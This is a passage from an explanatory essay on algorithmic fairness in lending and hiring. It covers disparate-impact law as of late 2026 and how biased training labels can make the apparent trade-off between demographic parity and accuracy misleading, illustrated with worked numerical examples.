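All of these costs assume a separate threshold for each group, which the 1991 Act forbids for employment tests. Computer scientists have tried to get around such restrictions with methods that use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these *disparate learning processes*. One example is the version of Kehrenberg and colleagues' target-label training that has no access to the group at decision time.

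Lipton and colleagues found three problems with the method. When other features are correlated with group membership, the model learns to treat the groups differently through those features, which defeats the purpose of hiding the group. When the features reveal the group only partly, the model discriminates among members of the same group. In general, the method also loses more accuracy than separate thresholds would for the same reduction in the gap.

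*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives hair length as an example of an irrelevant feature that a model can use to equalize the selection rates of women and men. If long hair raises an applicant's score because most long-haired applicants are women, a policy meant for women benefits long-haired men but not short-haired women.

The same difficulty affects the lender that sees only the score and therefore loses 12.8 points of accuracy to parity instead of 3.2. Within group A, it refuses 160 people with a 60 percent chance of repaying and accepts 160 people with a 30 percent chance. With separate thresholds, the lender would never refuse an applicant in favor of someone from the same group who is less likely to repay.

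An older attempt changed the test instead of the scoring. The Golden Rule Insurance Company sued the state of Illinois and the Educational Testing Service on behalf of five Black candidates who failed an insurance licensing exam in 1976. Under the settlement, the test makers set aside questions that fewer than about 40 percent of candidates answered correctly, then chose those on which Black and white candidates' results differed least. All candidates took the same test and had the same pass mark.

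The gap narrowed modestly. The questions with the smallest gaps tend to be the very easy and very hard ones, and the settlement excluded the hard ones. The National Academies committee thought the procedure would also make the test a worse predictor for every group, so it preferred adjusting the scores. The Golden Rule method might have been easier to defend in court, but it reduced accuracy and narrowed the gap less than adjusting the scores would have.

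### The law in late 2026

In April 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money.

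Title VII of the same Act covers employment, and Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. At trial, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

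At the last step, the worker would need to show that the employer could close part of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. This is often possible when many applicants score near one half. But the 1991 Act prohibits using a separate threshold for each group, which is the method that loses the least accuracy, so the worker has to find a different test or model that is nearly as accurate.

In June 2026 the Justice Department made such cases harder for the EEOC to bring. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to an employer's likely intent. The office argued that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its leading example is *Ricci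 v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them.

Under the office's reading of Title VII, aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to defend a practice as rational. The office also wrote that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts accepted that view, training a model to narrow a racial gap could be unlawful even when the model never receives anyone's race as an input. The separate thresholds of the 1980s and the group-blind methods designed to replace them would then face the same objection.

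Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Workers can still sue under Title VII and state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. An employer that stopped checking its selection rates because federal enforcement had weakened could therefore still lose a private lawsuit.

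In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations, but the statute would still ban separate cut-offs.

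This reverses the commission's recent approach to hiring software. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers could apply existing adverse-impact rules to AI selection tools. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the commission at the time, still defends that position. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the right question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to make employers answer it.

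In 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit. The audit gives each group's selection rate as a fraction of the highest group's rate, as in the federal four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum for that fraction.

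## When the recorded labels are biased

So far, an error has meant a decision that disagrees with the recorded label. If some labels are wrong, a correct decision can count as an error and a wrong one as correct. Parity may then appear to lower accuracy while actually raising it.

Suppose 50 in 100 applicants from group B would repay, the same share as in group A. The lender's labels come from loan officers' past assessments, and the officers wrongly marked 40 percent of B's repayers as defaulters. B's recorded base rate is then 30 percent, as in the earlier examples, but its true base rate is 50 percent. The error floor is the gap between the acceptance rate and the base rate, so it now has two values:

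| Acceptance rate in B | Fewest errors against the records | Fewest errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose 50 of every 100 applicants in group B would repay, but only 30 of those 50 have positive labels. A lender that accepts exactly the 50 repayers makes the right decision for everyone in B but disagrees with 20 of the 100 labels. A lender that accepts only the 30 people with positive labels matches every label but refuses 20 people who would have repaid. With 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, switching from the second policy to the first in B lowers overall accuracy measured against the labels by 4 points but raises true accuracy by 4 points.

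### The case that the trade-off is an artefact

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, criticized researchers for citing label bias as a reason to build fair models and then ignoring it when they measure accuracy. They simulated data in which every person has both a true label and a biased one. The true labels did not depend on the protected attribute, so the groups had equal true base rates, an assumption known as "we're all equal". They trained classifiers on the biased labels and measured their accuracy against both sets of labels. Against the biased labels, the classifiers closest to demographic parity were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary classifier. Against the true labels, they were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

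They repeated the test on the COMPAS arrest data, treating the recorded labels as true and training on a corrupted copy. Because the groups' recorded base rates differ, they first discarded test records until the rates were equal. When they skipped this step, the fairness constraints lowered accuracy against the original labels when the added bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large. Their support for parity is therefore conditional, and they leave practitioners to decide whether the assumption fits their own data.

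In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved a more general result. They also assumed equal true base rates, and that the best possible classifier is equally accurate in both groups. In their model, the training data are biased because some of group B's positive labels flip to negative at random and some of its members are missing. Under certain conditions, choosing the most accurate classifier on the biased data, subject to equal opportunity (equal true positive rates), gives the most accurate classifier for the real population. This holds for any amount of bias in their model if B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time.

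Equal opportunity works here because the label flips are random among B's repayers. Those who keep their positive labels are a random sample of B's repayers, so the true positive rate measured on the biased data is correct. Without a constraint, refusing all of B might look most accurate to the lender. Under equal opportunity, the lender would then have to refuse all of A's repayers too, which is not worthwhile if A is large.

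Blum and Stangl called demographic parity inadequate for this purpose. In their counterexample, 50 of every 100 people in B would repay, but the data contain only 25 of them, along with all 50 defaulters. A perfect classifier fails parity in these data because it accepts a third of B and half of A. To accept half of B in the data, the lender must also accept a quarter of B's defaulters. Among real applicants, it then accepts 62.5 percent of B but only 50 percent of A.

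That argument concerns missing people, and it doesn't carry over to wrong labels. An acceptance rate doesn't depend on labels, so a classifier that satisfies parity among real applicants also satisfies it after some labels flip. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, worked out when parity recovers the best classifier in Blum and Stangl's model. If the only bias is flipped labels, their condition reduces to:

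1 − 2δ > 2 × r × (1 − δ) × ν

Here δ is the error rate of the best classifier, r is B's share of the population (not an acceptance rate), and ν is the share of B's positive labels that flip. Blum and Stangl's condition for equal opportunity simplifies to the same inequality. So when flipped labels are the only bias, parity does exactly as well as equal opportunity in this model, and equal opportunity does better only when people are missing from the data.

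### When parity on biased records makes things worse

The inequality restates the earlier rule for the best common rate. Among people the best classifier accepts, the recorded chance of repaying is 1 − δ in A and (1 − ν) × (1 − δ) in B. The average of these two chances, weighted by group size, must be above one half, or a lower common rate will be more accurate on the recorded labels.

Suppose A and B have the same distribution of true scores, with 30 of every 100 applicants at 0.9, 20 at 0.6, 30 at 0.3 and 20 at 0.1. If 40 percent of the repayers in B lose their positive labels, a model trained on the records gives the applicants in B scores of 0.54, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06 instead. Without a parity constraint, the lender accepts 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B.

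With 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, the average marginal score at acceptance rates between 30 and 50 percent is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.36 ≈ 0.55. This is above 0.5, so the best common rate on the records is 50 percent, and the lender accepts 40 more people from B. Accuracy measured on the records falls by 1.1 points. But these 40 people actually have a 60 percent chance of repaying, so true accuracy rises by 0.8 points.

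With 500 applicants from each group, the average is 0.48, and the best common rate on the records is 30 percent. The lender reaches parity by refusing A's applicants at 0.6 and accepting nobody new from B, and true accuracy falls by 2 points. A fixed target of 50 percent would instead raise true accuracy by 2 points. So even when the groups really are equal, which is the assumption most favorable to parity, the effect on true accuracy depends on the common rate, and an algorithm that chooses the rate from biased records can choose badly.

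Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved a general version for a profit-seeking firm that trains on labels biased against B. Parity and equal true positive rates, when enforced on these labels, still hold among real applicants, but equal false positive rates do not. The firm's thresholds rise in both groups, so it accepts too few people from each and earns less than it would with correct labels. When B's true base rate is low enough, a small amount of bias moves B's threshold further under parity than under equal true positive rates.

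Parity has an advantage if assessors instead wrongly approve some of A's unqualified people, because it still holds among real applicants while equal true positive rates generally do not. Acceptance rates depend on scores, however, so parity fails if the scores themselves are wrong, for example because a test understates the ability of everyone in B.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on credit scores by lowering the recorded repayment probabilities of Black borrowers. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender without a fairness constraint would have refused the whole group. Every constraint they tried prevented this. On the Adult income data and a German credit dataset, classifiers trained on biased labels were sometimes more accurate on the original labels with a fairness constraint than without one.

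All these experiments added the bias artificially. *ABCFair* (2024) reports a rarer kind of test, on school performance data in which each student has both a biased and an unbiased label. Classifiers trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested on biased labels. When tested on the unbiased labels, they became more accurate as they became fairer, and the methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse. This is good evidence that the effect occurs outside simulations, though it comes from one dataset, chosen because its labels were known to be biased.

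### Is the trade-off a myth?

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, makes this argument to a legal audience. A model predicts a measurable proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Parole boards want to know who will commit a crime, but risk models predict who will be arrested, and police arrest Black people more often for reasons other than their conduct. Flagging fewer Black defendants can therefore make predictions less accurate about arrests but more accurate about crimes. This matters in disparate-impact cases, which can depend on whether a less discriminatory practice would work equally well.

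Despite the title, Cofone says the trade-off is real when three conditions hold: the fairness criterion ignores accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks the real one, and the recorded outcome is unbiased. Demographic parity always meets the first condition. His example is a model that detects skin cancer from images. Biopsies confirm the labels, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, so predicting cancer at equal rates across skin tones would mean unnecessary biopsies for some patients or missed cancers for others. He also accepts that equal loan approval rates can increase defaults if the lender's data predict repayment well. He considers real trade-offs uncommon because the conditions are so specific, but he does not survey actual systems.

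Random label errors that are equally common in both groups narrow the recorded gap between their base rates. If 10 percent of all labels are wrong, true base rates of 55 and 30 percent are recorded as 54 and 34 percent, so a 25-point gap becomes a 20-point gap. Parity then adds more errors when measured against the true labels than against the recorded ones. Only label errors that widen the gap support the claim that the trade-off between parity and accuracy is an artefact.

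The size of the bias also matters. Some studies Cofone cites estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely as white suspects to be arrested, while others put the gap between 9 and 22 percent. He acknowledges that a fairness constraint could correct too little or too much.

### What the biased data cannot reveal

A recorded base rate of 30 percent in B fits a true rate of 50 percent with 40 percent of repayers mislabelled. It fits a true rate of 40 percent with 25 percent mislabelled equally well, and a true rate of 30 percent with no errors at all. The best target is different in each case:

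| True base rate in B | Fewest real errors if B's rate is 30% | If it is 40% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

By this measure, a target of 50 percent is better for B than its recorded rate only if B's true rate is above 40 percent, the midpoint between the target and the recorded rate. That would mean more than a quarter of B's repayers were mislabelled.

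The records can sometimes rule out part of the range. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label, and that labels are right more often than not. If 40 percent of B's repayers had lost their positive labels at random, no group of similar applicants in B could have a recorded repayment rate above 60 percent. So if some part of B has a recorded rate of 90 percent, the officers mislabelled at most 10 percent of B's repayers. In general, a group's true base rate is at most its recorded rate divided by its highest score. The same reasoning for defaulters gives a lower limit.

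Suppose the mislabelling is random within each group. For the lender with four scores from the earlier sections, B's recorded rate is 30 percent and 10 of every 100 people in B have a score of 0.9, so B's true base rate is at most 0.3/0.9, or 33 percent. A's recorded rate is 50 percent and its lowest score is 0.1, so its true rate is at least 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44 percent. Random mislabelling therefore can't account for the whole gap between the groups. These limits no longer hold if the officers were harsher on B's borderline applicants than on its best ones, as biased officers may well be.

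The limits usually leave a wide range of possible true rates. In one of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets, 56 percent of men and 44 percent of women have positive labels, and the true rate shared by both groups could be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. They conclude that nobody can pick the right thresholds from biased data without outside information or assumptions.

Correcting biased labels may still leave a gap between the groups' true rates. In another of their datasets, 71 percent of male job candidates and 27 percent of female ones have positive labels. Women with a given degree receive positive labels two thirds as often as men with the same degree. If we assume that equally educated men and women are equally qualified, and that the men's labels are correct, the women's true rate is 41 percent. This correction narrows the gap from 44 points to about 30, and the rest remains because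 more of the women have only a bachelor's degree. Parity would then force errors whatever caused the difference in education, though an unjust cause may be a reason to accept those errors or to pay for more education.

Lenders also see repayment only for the people they accept. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that a firm that wrongly rejects someone as unqualified therefore never learns of its mistake. The records of accepted people can mislead in the opposite direction too. Without a constraint, the lender with four scores accepts 50 in 100 applicants from A, of whom 39 repay, and 10 in 100 from B, of whom 9 repay. The recorded repayment rates are therefore 78 percent in A and 90 percent in B, although the base rates among all applicants are 50 and 30 percent.

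Comparing error rates between groups doesn't reveal the bias either, because those rates are calculated from the same labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". The researchers corrupted the labels showing which parts of a celebrity photograph a model should mark. When they increased the corruption level from 50 to 75 percent, the accuracy gap between groups measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4 to 10 percent, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17 percent.

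### Test sets with equal base rates

Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto balanced the recorded base rates in their test data by discarding records, and Wick and colleagues did something similar with COMPAS. On such a test set, requiring equal acceptance rates no longer forces any errors, so methods that enforce parity look better.

The procedure measures how well the method works if the groups really have equal base rates. It can't show that the base rates are equal, because it produces equal base rates from any data. If it were applied to skin cancer images, it would produce a test set in which people with light and dark skin have melanoma equally often, and parity would look harmless there too.

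Wick and colleagues' use of the procedure was more defensible because they were running a simulation. They treated the resampled labels as the truth, corrupted them by a known amount, and tested which methods recovered the uncorrupted labels. They also reported results without resampling, which shows how much their result depends on it.

Discarding records does not correct biased labels, even if the true base rates are equal. In the example where half of B would repay but the officers marked 40 percent of those repayers as defaulters, the balanced test set has 60 positive and 140 negative labels in each group. A classifier that reproduces these labels accepts 60 people from each group and scores 100 percent accuracy with exact parity, although it refuses 40 people from B who would repay. A classifier that accepts everybody who would repay takes 60 of the 200 people from A and 100 of the 200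 from B, so it scores lower on accuracy and seems to discriminate against A.

Discarding records would be the right correction if the original data had too many of A's repayers, or too few of its defaulters, compared with the real population. Favier and colleagues call this selection bias and show that when the training data have it, a classifier that matches the fair population can have unequal acceptance rates on those data. Methods that force equal rates on those data will then overcorrect. This explains another of Wick and colleagues' results, in which two fairness methods disadvantaged the majority.

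In *Unlocking Fairness* (NeurIPS 2019), Wick and colleagues avoided the overshoot by equalizing acceptance rates on a separate, unlabelled sample that represented the real population. In a referee report that NeurIPS published, one reviewer called it a critical limitation that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair.

### Justifying a target above the recorded base rate

If the lender wants to accept 50 percent of group B, whose recorded base rate is 30 percent, and to claim that this makes its decisions more accurate, it needs evidence about the labels from outside the records.

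The most direct evidence comes from an audit, in which the lender draws a random sample of people in B with negative labels and checks each case by a method that doesn't rely on the original loan officers. In the example, 20 of every 70 negative labels are wrong. A sample of 200 would turn up about 57 wrong labels and give an estimated true base rate of 50 percent, give or take 4 or 5 points, which is clearly above the break-even point of 40 percent. The lender should also check positive labels and group A, because officers who were too harsh on one group may have been too lenient with the other.

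A small audit can also correct the model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a way to build an explicit model of the labelling errors into training. It reports that learning the amount of bias and the classifier together from biased data doesn't work, because many combinations fit equally well. A small subset with both biased and correct labels, or expert knowledge of how the errors arose, can determine the amount of bias. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) explores a way to find suspicious labels automatically, which might help an auditor decide which cases to check first.

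If money is short, checking labels may help more than collecting more records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which label bias harmed fairness considerably more than having too few people from the disadvantaged group did.

The lender may instead be able to replace the label with a better measure of the outcome. Favier and colleagues describe a US health care algorithm that used patients' costs to stand for their health needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A direct measure of illness avoids that bias. Similarly, the lender could use actual repayment instead of the officers' opinions. To learn how often rejected applicants repay, it could lend to a small random sample of them. Some of these loans would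 default, at a cost the lender could measure.

Sometimes neither is possible, or the evidence confirms the gap is real. The lender can still choose a target of 50 percent because it values equal access or thinks the gap has an unjust cause. This is a value judgement, and calling it a correction of the data hides the real errors, which in B are mostly loans to people who can't repay. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) follows Wick and colleagues in measuring accuracy in a hypothetical fair world, and somebody has to decide what that world looks like. A lender that isn't sure how far to trust its records can publish the true base rate at which its target breaks even, here 40 percent, so that people who disagree with the target can dispute that number.
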